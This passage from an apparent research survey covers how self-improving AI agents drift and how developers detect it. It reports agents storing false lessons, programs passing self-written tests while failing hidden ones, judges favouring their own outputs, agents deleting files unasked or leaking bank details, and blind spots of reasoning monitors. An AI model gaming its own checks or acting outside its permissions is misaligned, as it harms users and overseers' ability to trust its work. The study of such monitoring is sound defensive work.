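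The models could still produce the right answer, as could the science model that derived 68.4 grams but answered 0. Their chance of giving it at least once in eight attempts was 38 percentage points higher than in a single attempt.

The exact rates depend on how the agents retrieve records. These agents retrieved them at random, and when the researchers ranked records by similarity instead, the share of runs in which false records took over changed by 50 percentage points. The most practical result is that a fixed number of verified records did more good early than late, just as extra labels helped image classifiers most at the start.

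### Deciding what to store

An admission rule filters memories the way a confidence threshold filters pseudo-labels, and it has the same weakness if the agent rates wrong entries as highly as right ones. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an agent tries to pay for a booking change with travel certificates, which is not allowed. The system rejects the payment, but the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. An agent that reviewed this lesson with the same misunderstanding would approve it.

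*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has the model check each new fact against the text it came from. The model scores how well the text supports the fact five times, from 0 to 1, and the fact enters memory if the average is at least 0.7. Half of the facts in the tests were wrong. With the gate, wrong facts made up 34.1% and 36.7% of the facts stored from two sets of real conversations, and 1.2% of those stored from short artificial texts, a result Zhang and Li treat as an upper bound. For the first set of conversations, this works out to storing 29 of 50 correct facts and about 15 of 50 wrong ones.

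This check is somewhat independent because the model didn't write the source text. But the same model extracts the fact and judges it, so asking five times removes only its random errors. The tests on conversations also favoured the gate, because the researchers had already put the correct facts into the memory it used to judge new ones. If a memory is already mostly wrong, the same procedure can favour false facts over true ones. When Chen and colleagues admitted only records consistent with existing ones, false records rose to 99.3% of the memory for every model they tested. Labelling each record with its origin didn't help either, unless the label was related to whether the record was true.

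*Beyond Self-Reflection* separates the roles instead. Several different models attempt the task, a model that didn't attempt it writes the lesson, and reviewers must approve the lesson unanimously. This should catch a misunderstanding that only one model has. As in co-training, a mistake that all the models share would still be approved.

Both of these rules judge a lesson by its content, whereas *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests its effect on the agent's performance. Each candidate lesson has to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what result to expect. The agent then uses it temporarily on three groups of tasks: some where it should help, some that look similar but where it might mislead, and some that the agent could already do. The lesson enters memory only if it helps enough on the first group and does little damage on the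 other two. If it fails in a recognisable kind of situation, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again.

The second group would be decisive for the lesson about updating tests if it included a case where the test was right and the code was wrong. Reading the note might not be enough, because Liang and colleagues found that ratings of a note's breadth did not reliably predict how much harm it caused.

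Across tests on websites, apps and customer service, 3.6% of the updates that Tang and colleagues' system stored were harmful. Its check is the most independent of the three because programs score each task by its outcome, regardless of the agent's opinion of its lesson. But if the same tasks are used both to narrow a lesson and to approve it, the lesson may fit only those tasks, so the statistical guarantee requires fresh tasks for the final decision. The programs also score only what their designers chose to measure, so a lesson to delete files without asking could still pass.

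## How to detect drift, and what each test can miss

Signals that an agent produces about itself, such as its confidence and how often its answers agree with each other, are the easiest to collect but a poor guide to whether it has drifted. They come from the same model that may have gone wrong, and in the collapsed runs described earlier, both confidence and agreement could rise while accuracy fell. Tests that an agent writes for itself can fail in the same way.

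In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs that play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite its program and the tests for it. The researchers also scored the programs in hidden games, whose conditions differed slightly from those the model knew about. For example, a hidden game might repeat an action when the program had chosen it only once.

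In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 of the 35 did worse than random play in the hidden games. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest got a perfect score on the model's own tests but no points in the hidden games, where random play earns 68.

Part of this gap comes from the changed conditions, since a model can't write tests for a change it has no information about. But some models also lost skills they had acquired. In one run of the game Breakout, the program's hidden score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program still passed nearly all of the model's own tests.

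Guo, Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on any rule that accepts or rejects updates using only evidence the agent can see. If $\alpha$ is the share of good updates that the rule rejects and $\beta$ is the share of bad updates that it accepts, then

$$\alpha+\beta \ge 1-d,$$

where $d$ measures how different the evidence looks for good and bad updates, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If $d$ is 0.1, a rule that rejects only 10% of good updates must accept at least 80% of bad ones. Asking the agent to check its work more carefully helps only if it produces evidence that separates the two better.

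The proposed remedy, SEAL, compares each new program with the current one in a separate set of hidden games and shows the model only whether the update was accepted. With SEAL, the final Breakout score rose for all six models tested, from 7.9 to 30.0 in the best case. Showing the model the scores from those hidden games lowered the final score for five of the six.

The hidden audit had a smaller advantage when every method got the same number of attempts. The average final score was then 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the model's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the old program after a rejection. The audit also once wrongly accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8.

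### Models as judges of their own work

Developers often have a language model grade outputs that no program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether such judges favour their own outputs. They used requirements that a program can verify, so they could count how often each of 12 judges passed an output that had failed. On coding problems, eight of the 12 passed their own failed outputs significantly more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass a failed output if the output was its own rather than an unrelated model's.

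This bias may come from repeated errors rather than favouritism, since a model that misreads a requirement while writing a program will probably misread it again while grading. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias on another set of tasks but did not remove it.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that some measures confuse bias with quality, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge selections from a shared list of story requirements.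 The self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection, but they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, even if the label was false.

A constant bias in the judge matters less for detecting drift than a changing one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, unless the judge cannot detect any part of that change. If an agent grades itself, the judge changes too, so its biases may not cancel. The judge should therefore be a fixed version of a different model.

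Checks written by people also contain mistakes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems, and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The benchmark's maintainers then chose 500 tasks from those that passed the review, and a year later 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

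### Accuracy, self-reward and early warnings

The most direct test is to evaluate the agent on a small set of tasks that have known correct answers and are never used in training. These tasks can also be used to measure the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply, so checking a sample of the labels would have given some warning.

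A small test set can miss a fault that affects only one kind of task. If that kind makes up 2% of an agent's work, a random set of 150 tasks will contain about three examples. The test also misses any habit that leaves the final answer correct, such as deleting a file without asking.

A developer who has the true answers can also compare accuracy with the model's self-reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that the two diverged under every kind of self-made reward they tested. The comparison can show a problem before accuracy falls. In the 100-question example from the theory section, the gap between agreement and accuracy grew from 8 points to 40 while accuracy was still rising. This test doesn't work when the reward comes from an outside check, because there is no self-reward to compare.

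An agent's behavior may change before its reward does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes runs in which the reward fell about 15 steps after the number of turns per attempt jumped. It suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning, though the right threshold will differ between agents.

### Distance from the starting model

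Another test compares the current model's output probabilities with the original model's, usually as a KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty limits. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that this divergence, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much of its earlier skills a model had forgotten. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

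A small enough distance does give a guarantee. *TMS* (2026) proves that if a task has a score between 0 and 1, the average score cannot change by more than the average of

$$\sqrt{2D},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the original and current models' responses to a prompt. But $D$ adds up over the tokens of a response. At an average of 0.001 per token, a response of 500 tokens has a $D$ of 0.5, and the bound is then 1. The score could change by 100 points, so the theorem rules out nothing for most long agent runs.

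The guarantee also covers only the prompts the developer uses to measure the distance. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that measuring it on the current task can miss drift on earlier tasks. A coding agent might write almost the same bug fixes as before while refusing far fewer requests for malware. Even a correctly measured distance doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because learning a useful skill also moves a model away from its starting point.

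### Falling variety

A sudden drop in the variety of a model's answers can be a sign that it has begun to give one stock answer. He, Zuo and colleagues found that the entropy of a model's output fell faster when the model generated its own rewards than when the rewards came from true labels. Variety also falls when a model learns the right answers, so a developer needs to track accuracy alongside it.

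A model can keep giving varied answers and still fail. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), networks trained on their own majority votes gave the same answer to every input. When the researchers added a bonus that prevented this, the networks spread their answers evenly but in a pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance. The *RAGEN-2* experiments showed that an agent's reasoning can likewise stay varied while losing its connection to the situation.

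### Trait scores and their covariance with reward

A developer can detect the spread of a particular habit by scoring it directly at every checkpoint. The Price equation, derived earlier, then helps trace a change in the habit to a particular update. Soubki and colleagues estimate the equation's covariance term on prompts not used in training, by comparing how likely successive versions of the model are to write the same responses.

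Such estimates are harder for agents because their outputs are long. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 0.1% more likely, the whole run becomes 2.7 times as likely. A few runs with very large changes in probability can then dominate the estimate.

Before an update, a developer can run a check that takes less work, which is to compare how often a habit appears in passing and failing runs on the same tasks. If an agent deletes files without asking in 30% of the passing runs and 20% of the failing runs, training on that batch will probably make the habit more common. The link between the habit and success can change during training, so the developer has to repeat the check. With either method, a developer will miss a habit that nobody thought to score.

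### Reading internal features

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in a model's internal activity. For each of seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, they found a direction in that activity that separates prompts encouraging the trait from those discouraging it. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activity had moved along each direction. They had trained the monitor on earlier runs in which they knew how often the model gave misaligned answers.

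They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from new runs with four models, most of which learned from harmful data. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm by the time behaviour crossed the threshold.

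These models learned from data written by other people, so the error rates may differ for self-training. Harmless training also changes internal activity. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice shifted one model's power-seeking measure about twice as far as harmful content later did, without making its behaviour less aligned. To distinguish harmful drift from harmless changes, a developer needs access to the weights and a matched run on harmless data.

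### Retraining from the original model

Once a developer has found a fault, she can look for its source by retraining the original model on the stored outputs. If the fault returns, those outputs are enough to produce it. If it does not, the fault may depend on weights carried over from earlier rounds, or it may have arisen by chance. She can also rerun the whole loop with fresh outputs to test whether the filter tends to produce the fault.

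A single rerun is weak evidence, because a fault that appears in a quarter of runs will be absent from one rerun 75% of the time and from all five reruns 24% of the time. Retraining also can't expose a fault that the original model already had. For an agent with a memory, the equivalent test takes much less work, because the developer only has to empty the memory and repeat the task.

### SEABench: an agent and its twin

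*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that learns with an otherwise identical agent that does not. The agent is a personal assistant for a fictional user and has access to 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and finances. It learns by changing its instructions, memory or tools, while its weights stay fixed.

The benchmark has 48 task sequences, one for each combination of three places to store an update, four kinds of work and four kinds of harm. Each sequence begins with five tasks during which the agent can update itself. The researchers then switch learning off and give the agent and its twin five safety tests. A model judge decides whether a failure can be traced to something the agent stored earlier.

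Learning made the agents more capable. Across three models, they completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the twins. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the twins failed none.

That contrast partly reflects how the researchers chose the tests. They rewrote each task up to five times, looking for versions that the learning agent failed and the twin passed, so the 44% does not estimate how often such agents fail in ordinary use. Among all the versions they tried, the learning agent failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the twin failed 833 (24%). These are not base rates either, because the researchers were looking for failures throughout.

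The search could also produce leading requests. In one test, the user asked the agent to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and to include her insurance and bank details. The agent had stored a rule to always include insurance identifiers in administrative work, and it put the user's bank account number in its reply. The twin did not overshare. The stored rule may have made the difference, but the user had asked for the details.

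It is also hard to be sure that learning caused a particular failure. In 514 of the pairs only the learning agent failed, and in 242 only the twin did. If chance produces both kinds of mismatch equally often, it could account for up to 242 (47%) of the 514. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute failures only to learning as a whole. To prove that one stored update was responsible, they would need a twin that differed from the agent only in that update.

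They also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts. A program looks for risks that enter the agent's plan and are never corrected, and a language model then checks whether each risk is still present. On test runs of Kimi K2.5, the monitor caught 56 of 79 unsafe runs (70.9%) and raised false alarms on 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%). It caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by changed tools, where the agent's reasoning can look harmless even though the tool it calls contains the fault.

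These alarms are less useful when unsafe runs are rare. In the monitor's test, 41% of runs were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe in ordinary use, 10,000 runs would include 100 unsafe ones, and the monitor would catch about 71 of them. It would also flag about 960 safe runs, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The monitor also needs full reasoning, but Grok 4.3 encrypts its reasoning, and the summaries from GPT-5.6 Luna left out much of the evidence.

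| Test | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with true answers | Loss of real accuracy | Faults in rare kinds of task, and habits that leave the answer right |
| Gap between self-reward and accuracy | Growing confidence in wrong answers | Drift under a reward from an outside check |
| Distance from the original model | Large changes on the tested prompts | Changes on other prompts, and whether a change is harmful |
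| Variety of answers | A stock answer or lost alternatives | Varied answers unrelated to the question |
| Trait scores and covariance | The spread of a known habit | Habits that nobody scores |
| Internal features | Changes that behaviour may not yet show | Whether a change is harmful, without a matched run |
| Retraining from the original | Faults carried by the data or filter | Faults the original already had, and faults that return only sometimes |
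| A twin that doesn't learn | Failures that become more common with learning | Which stored update caused a failure |
| Reasoning monitor | Risks that appear in the agent's plan | Faults inside tools, and hidden reasoning |

### How many prompts a test needs

All of these tests can miss a change that is small compared with the noise. For a test that compares two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of prompts needed at each checkpoint is about

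$$n = 2.8^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

To detect a fall from 99% to 97% in how often a model refuses harmful requests, a developer needs about 770 prompts per checkpoint, according to the formula. These would produce about 8 failures to refuse before the change and 23 after it. A fall as large as the one that memory caused in the previous section's coding agent, from 99.4% to 54.4%, requires only about 10 prompts, though the formula is rough for so few and 20 would be safer. A developer who tests with 20 prompts will therefore notice a fall that large but will usually miss one from 99% to 97%.

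These numbers hold only if each prompt provides independent evidence. Six rewordings of one question provide less evidence than six different questions, because a model tends to answer them alike. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that maximum, a test that needed 770 prompts would need about 2,300.

Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, testing an unchanged model at 20 checkpoints gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Kaplan recommends first sampling the same model twice. The true difference is then zero, so any difference in the results shows how much noise to expect.

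### Why one run is not enough

Testing a trained agent on more prompts measures that agent better, but doesn't show what would have happened if the developer had trained it again. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two kinds of web-browsing agent with memory three times in each setting. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and by 7.8 points with one of the memory methods. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of the 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so any single comparison is weak evidence.

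The order of the tasks also mattered. On the benchmark WebArena, the same memory method raised success by 1.5 points in the usual order, a gain small enough to be chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the method lowered success by 4.5 points. The usual order starts with easier tasks, so the agent can store useful lessons before it meets the hard ones. Testing only in that order would have made learning seem helpful.

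If repeated runs of a training method typically differ from their average by 3 points, a developer who compares two methods with one run each can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, however many prompts she uses. With five runs of each method, she can detect differences of a little over 5 points. She needs the extra runs to show that a training method causes a change, but not to show that one particular agent has changed.

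### Changed behaviour and changed objectives

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that a model's objectives have changed, and testing behaviour in only one setting can miss a change in objectives. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, 75% of them subtly harmful, and tested whether it would take resources or powers it didn't need. When the model could reason before answering, it behaved almost exactly like a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often than that version. An internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in a model trained entirely on harmful advice.

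A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have missed a large change in the weights. The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so the result doesn't show that the model had acquired a new objective and was hiding it. The change is also hard to describe as one consistent value, because the same weights behaved so differently with reasoning on and off.

To detect a changed objective, a developer has to give the original and current versions choices where different objectives would lead to different actions, as with the refund agent in the introduction. For example, if she suspects that a coding agent now aims to pass tests instead of writing sound software, she can give both versions some tasks whose visible tests cover every requirement and others whose visible tests cover only half. If the current version neglects the untested half more than the original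 did, its effort may have shifted towards the tests.

The agent might also have lost the skill. She can check this by asking it to complete only the untested half. If it succeeds, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, but the agent could still believe that the tests define the whole job. She could correct that belief and test again on tasks the correction doesn't mention, which would help show whether the agent misunderstood the job or has a different aim.

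This design compares two differences, so it needs about four times as many tasks as a simple before-and-after test to detect an effect of the same size, with twice as many in each of four conditions. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Two model judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. More obvious tests didn't show less drift, but Kaplan could not rule out that recognition affected the results.

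### A test schedule for one agent

The following schedule is the author's synthesis, and no study has tested it as a whole. It is for a coding agent that trains every week for 20 weeks on its own successful bug fixes. A fix counts as successful if it passes test suites that engineers wrote. Each round of training starts from the previous round's weights.

| When | What the developer does | How she uses the result |
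|---|---|---|
| Before training | Saves the original weights, fixes a judge from another model family and tests the original twice | Estimates the noise |
| Every week | Runs 200 bugs with hidden tests, counts turns, and compares how often the agent deletes files without asking in passing and failing runs | Keeps the previous version if hidden accuracy clearly falls, and changes the filter if it favours deletion |
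| Every fourth week | Tests 1,300 different harmful requests with reasoning on and off, and gives the agent tasks with incomplete tests | Compares the results with the original model |
| After an alarm | Repeats the test on new prompts, then retrains five copies of the original on the stored runs | Looks for the cause in the data if the fault returns, or in chance and carried-over weights if it doesn't |

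The weekly test is meant to catch a collapse. With 200 bugs and a starting success rate of 60%, it can reliably detect only a fall of about 14 points or more, so it will miss a slow decline. The hidden bugs must stay out of training, and the agent should never see its scores on them.

The monthly tests compare the agent with the original because small weekly changes add up. If the refusal rate falls by half a percentage point each week, each weekly comparison will probably miss the change, but after four weeks it totals two points. Running five monthly tests at two reasoning settings makes ten comparisons. Limiting each to a 0.5% false-alarm rate keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%, but raises the number of requests needed from 770 to about 1,300.

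The schedule still tests only the habits on the developer's list. To look for others, she could read 100 randomly chosen runs in full each month. If 3% of runs contain a new habit, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 will contain it, though she still has to notice that something is wrong.
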